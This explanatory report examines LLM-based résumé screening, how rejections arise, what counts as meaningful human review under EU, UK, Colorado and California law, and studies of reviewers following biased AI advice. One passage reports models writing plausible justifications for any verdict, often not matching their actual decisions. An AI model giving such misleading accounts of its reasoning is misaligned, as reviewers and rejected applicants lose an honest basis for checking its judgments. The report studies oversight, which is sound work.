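# Human oversight and testing of language-model hiring systems

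## How does a language model come to reject a job applicant?

Many employers use software built on large language models to sort job applications before a recruiter reads them. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The employer supplies a résumé and a job description, and the model returns a verdict, a score or a ranking. The screening system consists of the model, its instructions, the job criteria, the surrounding software, the people who use it, and the cutoff, which is the score or rank below which applicants do not go forward. The employer uses the system, and the vendor builds or sells it. European Union law calls them the deployer and the provider.

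If a screening system puts forward 100 of the 2,000 people who apply for a vacancy, the employer rejects the other 1,900, most of them without anyone opening the file. Large employers see bigger numbers than these. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Many of the 1,900 rejected applicants will not have met the employer's criteria for going forward. Rejecting an applicant who did meet them is a wrongful rejection.

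### From the application to the rejection message

The applicant first fills in a form and uploads a résumé. The form often includes a few yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application at once, without the use of a language model.

For everyone else, software turns the résumé into plain text. This is hard because résumés are laid out visually, while many models receive only a sequence of words. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Alibaba uses in its own human-resources platform. About 20% of the résumés examined in the paper had several columns or another layout that breaks the usual reading order. Software that reads straight across such a page mixes the lines of a sidebar into the job history. Alibaba's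 system converts each file to PDF, collects the embedded text, runs character recognition on any images, and uses a trained detector to find the blocks of the page and put them in order. A small language model then picks out employers, job titles, dates and degrees. For long passages, the model returns line numbers and ordinary software copies the original wording, which prevents paraphrasing. The software also discards any job whose employer and title do not appear in the source file. Vendors differ in how carefully they do this. If a job goes missing at this stage, later stages work without it unless someone opens the original résumé.

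The employer must also state what it is looking for. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a general design for an LLM screening system that separates the job requirements, the screening rules that turn an assessment into a decision, and the permissions that determine who may waive a rule. In the paper's example, a backend software engineering job requires backend experience, REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL and automated testing, while Docker is only preferred. A screening rule might then advance every applicant who has all the required qualifications.

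These criteria reach the model inside a prompt, the written instructions that accompany each résumé. Prompts vary greatly in length and detail. The one in *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026), built for graduate hiring in Japan, tells the model to act as a careers adviser with 25 years of experience. It lists the evaluation criteria, shows a few sample résumés with their marks, and asks for scores from 0 to 10 on content, structure and language, plus an overall verdict of high or low quality. Two of those three headings concern how the applicant writes, so the choice of criteria gives writing a lot of weight before the model processes any résumé. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) used a prompt of only a few sentences to compare candidate-search tools. It gave the model a search query and two profiles, and told it to pick the better match,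 check for over- or underqualification, and explain its choice very briefly.

The model then produces its judgment, in one of six forms that Roy and colleagues compared.

| Form of judgment | What the model returns | What it leaves for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | One of two verdicts | Whether to accept the verdict, with no sign of how close the case was |
| Grade | A suitability grade from 1 to 5 | Which grades go forward, and whom to prefer within a grade |
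| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | Where to put the cutoff |
| Checklist | "Present", "absent" or "unclear" for each qualification | How much each item counts, what to do about "unclear", and the verdict itself |
| Comparison of two résumés | The stronger candidate, or a tie | Whether either one is good enough |
| Ranking of several résumés | An order from strongest to weakest | How far down the list to go, and whether anyone on it meets the criteria |

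The checklist leaves the most for a person to decide and the two-way verdict the least, but only if a person actually makes the remaining decisions. An employer can use an automatic rule to turn a checklist into a decision, or require a manager to approve every "reject". Roy and colleagues removed qualifications from otherwise unchanged résumés and found that the forms also differ in how well they reflect a missing qualification.

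When a model gives grades or scores, someone must choose a cutoff. The employer may set a threshold, such as 70 points, and let through every applicant who reaches it, or it may take the top 100 whatever their scores. A fixed threshold is risky because models use the same scale differently. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlist-or-reject verdicts was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that keeps its old threshold when the vendor changes the underlying model may therefore unintentionally change who goes forward.

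A recruiter usually sees the results on a dashboard and selects people to interview. Everyone else eventually gets a rejection message. Mike Bradshaw of Pinpoint, which sells hiring software, told SHRM, the American professional body for human-resources staff, that many recruiters automate rejection emails triggered by basic criteria such as location or experience. He added that AI still rarely made nuanced hiring decisions by itself.

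### A low rank can do the work of a rejection

Some systems reject applicants outright. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the case where an applicant scores below a set threshold and the system rejects the application before a recruiter can review it.

Applicants can also be rejected without such a rule. Suppose the system in the running example only ranks the 2,000 applicants and leaves every decision to the recruiter, who has time to read only the top 100 files. Reading the other 1,900 at five minutes each would take about 158 hours, or four working weeks. When the employer fills the post, the software sends a rejection to everyone still on the list. The applicant ranked 101st lost the job when the recruiter ran out of time, although nobody chose a cutoff.

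The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see the scores and the candidates' answers, and has been trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions made without meaningful human involvement, even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates got a proper human assessment. The ICO frequently saw signs of this pattern in the employers it spoke to, whose managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

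### How an LLM differs from a keyword filter or a scoring formula

Employers automated initial résumé screening long before LLMs. A keyword filter searches the résumé for given terms. A scoring formula adds up points, say two for each year of experience and five for a relevant degree. Both are crude, but anyone can read the rule, and the same résumé always gets the same result. However, they miss applicants who use different terms. Xu and colleagues note that older matching software may not recognise "software developer" and "software engineer" as the same role. An LLM handles free text much better, and it can connect a described project to a skill the applicant never named.

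Wording that ought not to matter can change how a language model ranks applicants. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates in 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in polished AI prose, and with the jumbled text that poor extraction produces. The evidence of competence stayed the same. They scored each version and checked whether the higher-scoring candidate in each pair stayed ahead. In the main comparison of six LLMs, the order changed in 29% to 46% of cases. It changed in 4% to 5% of cases for two keyword-matching methods, but the test favoured those methods because the rewritten résumés kept many of the exact phrases they look for. The LLMs were small open models, and stronger ones may well do better.

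An LLM can also give different results for the same input, because it draws each next word from a set of probabilities. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) put 572 résumés through the same scoring procedure seven times. They averaged the scores, took the top five in each pool as the reference shortlist, and counted how many of those five dropped out in a single run. On average, 18% dropped out with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because of ties at the cutoff. Laya, which returns probabilities over fixed answers and writes no text, gave identical results every time. Earlier models also varied. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found some systems almost constant on identical résumés, while one configuration of Google's Gemini gave an underqualified résumé ratings whose standard deviation was 29.5% of their mean.

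An LLM can also write reasons for whatever verdict it has produced. If asked to justify rejecting an applicant, it will write a paragraph about thin experience, and it can usually justify shortlisting the same person too. When a keyword filter rejects an applicant, the reason is the rule it applied, whereas an LLM's stated reason is more generated text. Roy and colleagues found that the decisions of the models they tested often did not match the justifications.

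Most employers add LLMs to their existing hiring systems instead of replacing them. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, working systems combine LLM components with keyword search, hard filters and human review. A rejected applicant may have been rejected at any of these stages.

### A chatbot on the desk and a product from a vendor

Employers use LLMs in hiring in two ways. A recruiter may paste résumés into a general chatbot and ask which candidate looks best. Or the employer may buy an LLM-based product, often as part of its applicant tracking system, the database that stores applications and moves them from stage to stage. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) notes both uses, in ad hoc decisions and in large-scale pipelines.

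A purchased product normally puts every applicant for a job through one configuration, which the employer can inspect or at least ask the vendor about. With a chatbot, the recruiter may word the request differently each time, and the employer may not know about it. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, therefore asked whether the model was general or adapted to the company, and whether the account was personal or belonged to the business. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters use general models without their employer's approval. They also suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies officially use such models without adapting them to hiring, but say that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

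### How many employers use these systems

The best American figures come from SHRM, which surveyed human-resources (HR) professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 39% said their HR function used AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, and it did not weight the answers. "AI in recruiting" also includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share that lets a model judge applicants is presumably below 27%. In the European Union, 20% of companies used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

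Companies with something to sell report much higher use of AI in hiring. MyPerfectResume sells résumé-writing tools, and its March 2026 survey of 1,000 American HR employees, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. A figure of roughly 90% also circulates, and Castleman and colleagues repeat it with the word "allegedly".

Figures for automatic rejection are even less reliable. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, 71% of business leaders said their organisation let AI reject candidates without human oversight. Resume Genius, a competitor, found in 2026 that only 6% of hiring managers let AI advance or reject people with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Zinc, which sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff and found that 37% automated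 rejections entirely. The three firms asked different people different questions, and all have a commercial interest in the subject, so their figures cannot support an estimate of how common automatic rejection is.

The *Introduction* to the 2026 report on recruitment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes how it contacted 37 employers during 2025, read their documents and in some cases watched demonstrations of their tools. The ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, although most of the 37 had thought it unlikely that the rules on such decisions applied to them. The ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use automated tools, so the proportion can't be generalised to all employers. The finding suggests that surveys asking employers whether they reject people automatically will undercount the practice, because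 some employers don't realise they are doing it.

### What employers want from it

Employers mainly want speed. Those that spoke to the ICO reported shorter hiring times, stronger candidates in the final rounds and better retention, though the ICO did not check outcomes. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, 2025) reports 1.70 hours of work per qualified candidate with an LLM-based system, compared with 3.33 hours for an experienced recruiter. The trial covered 64 applicants for a single programming job, and people from the company behind the system wrote the paper.

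The other attraction of using an LLM is consistency, since software does not tire and a tired recruiter may judge the four-hundredth résumé differently from the fourth. However, repeated runs by Ul Haq and colleagues show that an LLM is not necessarily consistent either.

Human recruiters working without these systems also screen applicants unfairly. Economists have tested human screening for decades by sending employers matched applications that differ in a name or another sign of the applicant's background. Bertrand and Mullainathan documented racial discrimination this way in the United States in 2004, and later studies found discrimination in private-sector hiring in India. Recruiters with thousands of résumés and little time also overlook good applicants of every background. An employer that stops using its screening system returns to these problems, so a fair assessment has to compare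 the system's wrongful rejections with those its recruiters would have made without it.

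## What makes human review meaningful?

Human review is meaningful when a trained person weighs the evidence, does not default to the system's output, and has the authority to change the decision. Whether a reviewer makes any difference to an applicant depends on what they can see, what they know, how much time they have, and whether they are free to disagree with the system. Employers that use a screening system can usually name someone who approves the results, but a rejection without meaningful review is still a solely automated decision.

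The fullest legal definition of meaningful human review is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which governs decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The employer must designate a trained reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data used and the principal factors behind it, though the vendor need not disclose its source code or other trade secrets. The definition does not address how much time the reviewer has or whether anyone reviews the rejected applicants as well as the favoured ones, both of which matter a great deal in hiring.

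### What a reviewer needs, and what failure looks like

A reviewer has authority if they can move an applicant from the rejection list to the interview list and the change stands. Some reviewers can only add a comment, or need a senior manager's approval to depart from the ranking. Others formally have the power but know that their manager will question every exception. The first draft of Colorado's implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required employers to protect reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management. The ICO asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect. A recruiter can't do this if they first see the list after the rejection emails have gone out.

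Competence means knowing the job well enough to recognise a qualification that the applicant has described in an unexpected way. Suppose an engineering post requires experience with REST APIs, and an applicant writes that she built a web service in FastAPI, a common tool for making them. A model may mark the requirement as unmet. A reviewer who has never worked with programmers may then search the résumé for "REST", find nothing and confirm the rejection. Under the Colorado draft, the expertise required would depend on the type of decision and how badly it can hurt the applicant.

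The primary evidence is the applicant's résumé, answers to questions, and any work sample. A reviewer who sees only a score and a paragraph of reasons can check whether the two agree, but not whether either fits the applicant. They also can't tell if the software dropped a job from the résumé while extracting the text.

Reviewers also have to know the system's limits. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model can score the same résumé differently on a second run will treat the difference between 69 and 71 as real when the cutoff is 70. Employers depend on vendors for much of this knowledge, and the Colorado act requires vendors to document known limitations and supply instructions for human review. The UK's draft guidance calls for training and qualifications that let the reviewer understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law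 firm Covington.

None of the legal tests sets a minimum time, but the duty to consider evidence implies one. A manager who approves 1,900 rejections in an hour spends less than two seconds on each. Nobody can read a file that quickly, so the manager's training and authority make no difference. Rushed review is also the easiest failure for an outsider to detect, provided the software records when the reviewer opened each file and for how long.

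Defaulting to the output is much harder to detect. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, can affect a reviewer who opens every file but reads it with the score already in mind. From outside, that reviewer looks the same as a careful one who agrees with a good system. Under Colorado's second draft of its rules, dated 6 October 2026, the state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome matched it, which brings the decision under the act. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would cover a trained reviewer who independently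 reaches the same result, so he argues that employers lose a reason to have reviewers at all.

Crenshaw is right that a reviewer's agreement with the system does not by itself show deference, but it does not show independence either. The draft lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Putting the burden on the employer seems reasonable, because only the employer has access to better evidence. An employer that keeps no record of what its reviewers looked at will struggle to meet that burden.

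Finally, reviewers need to see applicants the system rejected as well as those it favoured. A reviewer who reads only the favoured applicants' files can catch an unqualified person the system put forward, but will miss everyone it wrongly rejected, however conscientious and well trained the reviewer is.

### What the UK regulator found when it looked at employers

The ICO's report on recruitment, published on 31 March 2026, is the best evidence of how far ordinary practice falls short of these requirements. The regulator was in contact with the 37 employers from March 2025 to January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, and also used research on public attitudes and its earlier audits of vendors. To find out whether automated tools were supporting decisions or making them, it asked whether a person in each process had the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome, or was simply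 applying the system's output.

Most of the employers described their tools as decision support. The tools typically gave each candidate a "fit" score, computed from written applications or skills tests using weights the recruiter had set for traits such as adaptability. Employers said they required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and manually select candidates for the next stage. They argued that this made the process human. The ICO disagreed in many cases. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

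The employers volunteered, and the ICO judged their processes mostly from documents and explanations, so the study does not measure how often managers changed an outcome. It still shows that an employer's own description of its process is weak evidence, even when the employer is answering a regulator.

The ICO's case of the red, amber and green candidates shows how an employer can get human review wrong even when the manager has nearly all the authority, access and training that the usual definitions require. Suppose the system rates 150 of the 2,000 applicants in the running example green, 350 amber and 1,500 red. The manager reads the green applications, opens 50 of the amber ones, and glances down the list of reds before rejecting them.

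Whether a decision is solely automated has to be settled candidate by candidate. The 150 candidates marked green had meaningful human involvement in their decisions. The 1,500 marked red did not, because glancing at a colour is not considering a candidate. Of the 350 marked amber, the 50 whose answers the manager weighed received a human decision. The other 300 did not if the manager rejected them unread, even though all 350 went through the same process. In that case, 1,800 people received a solely automated decision, even though the employer's managers have full access, full authority and proper training.

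The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who uses a tool that ranks candidates on their interview answers. The recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate. The tool could be identical to the red, amber and green one, but the ICO counts this process as meaningful involvement because the recruiter weighs the recommendation for every candidate, including the lowest ranked.

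### When the law requires a person to look

The main laws describe a competent reviewer in similar terms. They differ more in when an employer has to provide one.

| Law | Must a person review every decision? | What the employer may do instead | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In principle yes, where the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect | Automate fully under one of three exceptions, with safeguards such as human intervention on request | In force since 2018 |
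| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No, the employer chooses | Automate fully and apply safeguards, including human intervention on request | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, but competent people must oversee the system | Nothing, since the duty concerns the system and not each decision | 2 December 2027 for hiring systems |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, only on request after an adverse outcome | Decline a review that is not commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
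| California privacy rules | No, the employer chooses | Offer an opt-out or a human appeal, unless the hiring exception applies | 1 January 2027 |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the strictest of these as written. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

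Article 22 does not define human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also give employers some leeway, noting that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one post may be unable to draw up a shortlist without first using fully automated means to remove irrelevant applications. That leeway covers people who plainly don't qualify, but it is much harder to extend to a qualified applicant ranked 101st. Breaches can be expensive, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

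In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's credit score if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In the case before the court, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's estimate of how likely that person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, much as a hiring vendor might argue that it only supplies a score and the employer decides. The court relied on a German court's finding that too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It also pointed to the gap that would result if only the lender counted as making a decision, since the agency could explain the score but the lender could not.

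The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to hiring is a further step. The parallel is close when a vendor scores applicants and employers rarely consider anyone below a certain score. But SCHUFA builds scores from its own records, while many hiring vendors process applications on the employer's behalf, which makes the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection. Calling the score a "recommendation" offers little protection in either case, because the court looked at what happened to people with low scores.

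The UK inherited Article 22, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and the ICO classes fit scores as profiling. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

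An employer in the UK can have a person meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, which takes those decisions outside the rules on automated decisions. Or it can automate the decisions, provided it tells candidates about them, lets candidates make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask. Automation is much more restricted when it uses sensitive information such as health data. The employer then needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and must meet further conditions. Résumés often hint at such information, for instance by explaining a long illness.

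The ICO's detailed guidance on these provisions is still a draft. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code and was collecting evidence for it into late November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The draft guidance is nonetheless clear that the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output, and be able to challenge or override it, according to the summary in the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

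The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires vendors to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output in any case. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

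These duties apply to the system as a whole. An employer could meet them with a trained team that watches for anomalies, samples outputs and steps in when necessary, without reading every application. The AI Act does not replace Article 22 of the GDPR, so an employer with good oversight may still be making solely automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits.

The AI Act's duties for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by then is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys a screening system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties applying. However, vendors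 of LLM-based products often replace the underlying model, and a replacement after the start date would trigger the duties if regulators treat it as a substantial modification.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 act that never took effect. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explain in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the new version drops the earlier duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. The law therefore relies more on individual review. Employers may reject people automatically, but an applicant whom a covered system helped to reject can ask for meaningful human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

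Managers left to themselves usually read the favoured candidates, whereas the Colorado right to human review belongs only to people with an adverse outcome. But the review may come too late. The employer has 30 days after the decision to notify the applicant and, under the August draft rules, another 45 days after a request to finish the review. Even an applicant who asks on the day the notice arrives may therefore wait 75 days from the decision, by which time someone else may have the job. The draft would suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but in hiring it often won't be possible.

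Much depends on the meaning of "commercially reasonable". The August draft lists factors including the harm to the applicant, whether it is reversible, the employer's size, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The employer bears the burden of proof. The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the outcome severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. Its examples of that presumption concern housing, so it is unclear how the presumption would apply to a lost job opportunity.

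Another example in the August draft would weaken the definition if employers applied it to hiring. In the example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and no further review is necessary. A recruiter who followed this example could confirm that an applicant scored 68 against a cutoff of 70 and close the case. But the credit score is a fact about the customer that the shop's system receives from outside, whereas an LLM's fit score is the judgment that the applicant disputes. The act itself requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence, which in hiring should mean reading the application.

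Colorado had not settled the rules when it held its public hearing on 26 October 2026. The act requires the Attorney General to adopt them by 1 January 2027, which is also when the law takes effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Business and consumer groups want changes in opposite directions. Crenshaw argues that the October draft's section on human review is too prescriptive because he says the act requires only a trained person with authority to override. His summary omits the act's provisions on primary evidence and information about the system, and its ban on defaulting to the output. EPIC, a privacy organisation that commented jointly with two consumer and children's groups, fears that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

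**California's hiring exception.** California's rules also start on 1 January 2027, and they apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an employer is outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise, the employer must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

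Employers do not have to offer even an opt-out or an appeal if they use the system solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Much résumé screening could fit this description. An employer relying on the exception presumably needs evidence that its system works, so California in effect allows testing of the system to replace human review of individuals. The rules also exempt many small firms and non-profits. Unlike Colorado, California sets thresholds, covering only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

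### Three hard cases

Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter opens only the top 100 files, reading each with care. No rule in the software rejects anyone. Although a person chose to stop at 100, that choice was about the recruiter's workload and involved no judgment of any applicant. The ranking determined which 1,900 files went unread, and nobody could alter its effect on those applicants without opening their files. By the ICO's reasoning, those rejections are solely automated. They also fail California's test, since no one analysed the output for those applicants alongside other information. Colorado lists ranking among the ways an output can affect a decision.

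A rejection is not automated just because no one read the application. If the recruiter had read the first 100 applications to arrive and ignored the other 1,900, that would have been a poor way to hire, but no automated assessment would have determined which applications went unread.

A manager who sets the job requirements, weights and cutoff but sees no applicants is not meaningfully involved, according to the ICO, because that work happens long before any decision about a real person and cannot change a specific outcome. The manager may have spent days on the criteria and may understand the system better than anyone else in the company, but has no chance to catch mistakes in individual cases. For example, a manager who made five years' experience essential would never see an applicant with four exceptional years.

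Jurisdictions may differ on whether their rules cover software that only applies a preset rule. Inside Privacy reports that under the UK draft guidance, a system makes no "decision" if it applies a rule a person has already set, such as accepting some types of payment card and declining others. A yes-or-no question about the right to work seems similar. Marmor and colleagues, however, read Colorado's act as covering software that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. Crenshaw wants Colorado to exclude "if-then" cutoffs, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion.

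His argument holds for a rule whose inputs are plain facts, but not for a cutoff applied to an LLM's score. Even if a manager sets the cutoff at 70, the model determines who falls below it by interpreting phrases such as "strong communication skills" in ways the manager never specified.

In some systems, a person considers every applicant, with full authority and enough time, but reads a summary written by the model instead of the résumé. This is not meaningful review under Colorado's definition, because the reviewer has not considered the résumé, which is relevant, available primary evidence. It would have difficulty meeting California's test for the same reason. The reviewer can disagree with the model's conclusion, but not on the basis of anything the model left out.

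Colorado's act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, and summaries that come without a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. These exclusions leave a gap. If a recruiter rejects people based on neutral summaries written by an LLM, the employer may fall outside the act altogether, and the applicant then has no right to have anyone read the résumé. Whether the employer is exempt depends largely on how neutral a summary can be. Condensing three pages into five lines requires choosing what to leave out, and a phrase like "limited leadership experience" is already an assessment. An employer that wants to rely on the exclusions would be wise to check what its summaries contain.

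### Does reviewing everyone defeat the purpose?

Employers buy these systems because they cannot read every application. If a person must weigh the evidence for all 2,000 applicants, the employer has paid for the software and still has to do the four weeks of reading. On this view, a strict definition of meaningful review amounts to a ban on automated screening and would send employers back to tired recruiters skimming résumés.

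The ICO agrees that automated hiring tools make recruitment faster and more efficient, and that they necessarily reduce human involvement because that is their purpose. But it argues that candidates will not trust a process unless it is fair and consistent, and that human involvement can serve as a safeguard only if it extends to every candidate, not just high scorers. An employer that finds this impractical may automate the decisions openly and apply the legal safeguards.

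That answers the objection under UK law, because nobody has to read 2,000 files. But the employer may not automate 1,900 rejections and describe them as human decisions, which denies those applicants both a real review and the safeguards that would have replaced it. Automating the rejections openly and reviewing them on request also takes much less time than reviewing every file. If 5% of the 1,900 rejected applicants asked for human review, someone would have to read 95 files, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each.

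Human review on request offers limited protection against wrongful rejection because it reaches only the applicants who ask, and someone who receives a standard rejection email has little reason to suspect that the software misread their résumé. Those who do ask may be the most confident or best informed applicants rather than those with the strongest cases. In the EU, an employer can rely on such safeguards instead of routine human review only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

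## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a model's mistakes, but they also accept many bad recommendations and overturn some good ones. In an experiment with known right answers, professional recruiters using a fairly accurate tool did worse than if they had accepted all its advice. Records from real recruiting are more favorable to recruiters, but they measure how evenly recruiters chose between men and women, not how often they were right.

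### What people do with a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés with a simulated AI. For each vacancy, participants read a job description and five men's résumés, and had four minutes to choose three to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT and used ratings from 40 other people to choose the most similar ones, so the four main candidates were about equally qualified. Names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated race. The 16 occupations included eight well-paid ones, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

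Each participant screened candidates for four vacancies, the first without advice. The other three came with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. Neutral advice favoured one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice favoured both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The researchers set the moderate bias by running the résumés through three real language models and copying the rates at which those models favoured white candidates. They also tested the reverse of each bias.

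Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to give one racial group two places. The table shows how often white candidates got two places.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
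| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Under severe bias, they followed the AI a little less closely but still chose the favoured group in 85% to 91% of cases.

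The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and were not recruiters. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Many had some experience of hiring or managing people, but this made no significant difference to their choices. The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 screening trials because the participant had picked the unqualified fifth candidate, whom the AI never recommended, so the published results describe people who were at least somewhat attentive.

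Distrusting the advice did little to protect participants from its influence. After the task, 8% of participants rated the recommendations as poor. When severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice. Another 15% said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. Their choices moved by only 4 points on average when the severe bias matched common stereotypes, favouring white men for well-paid jobs and non-white men for low-paid ones, but by 49.3 points when the bias ran the other way. They may have found the stereotypical bias easier to recognise because it was familiar. These groups are small (8% of 528 is about 42 people), and the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory.

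Some participants took an implicit association test before screening. The test, which many employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words such as "competent". Among people who took it first, the preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs was 13.0 points higher and the preference for Hispanic candidates was 12.7 points higher, but none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant. There was also no significant change in how strongly the recommendations swayed people. The paper therefore supports a weaker claim than the University of Washington's announcement that bias dropped by 13% among people who began with the test.

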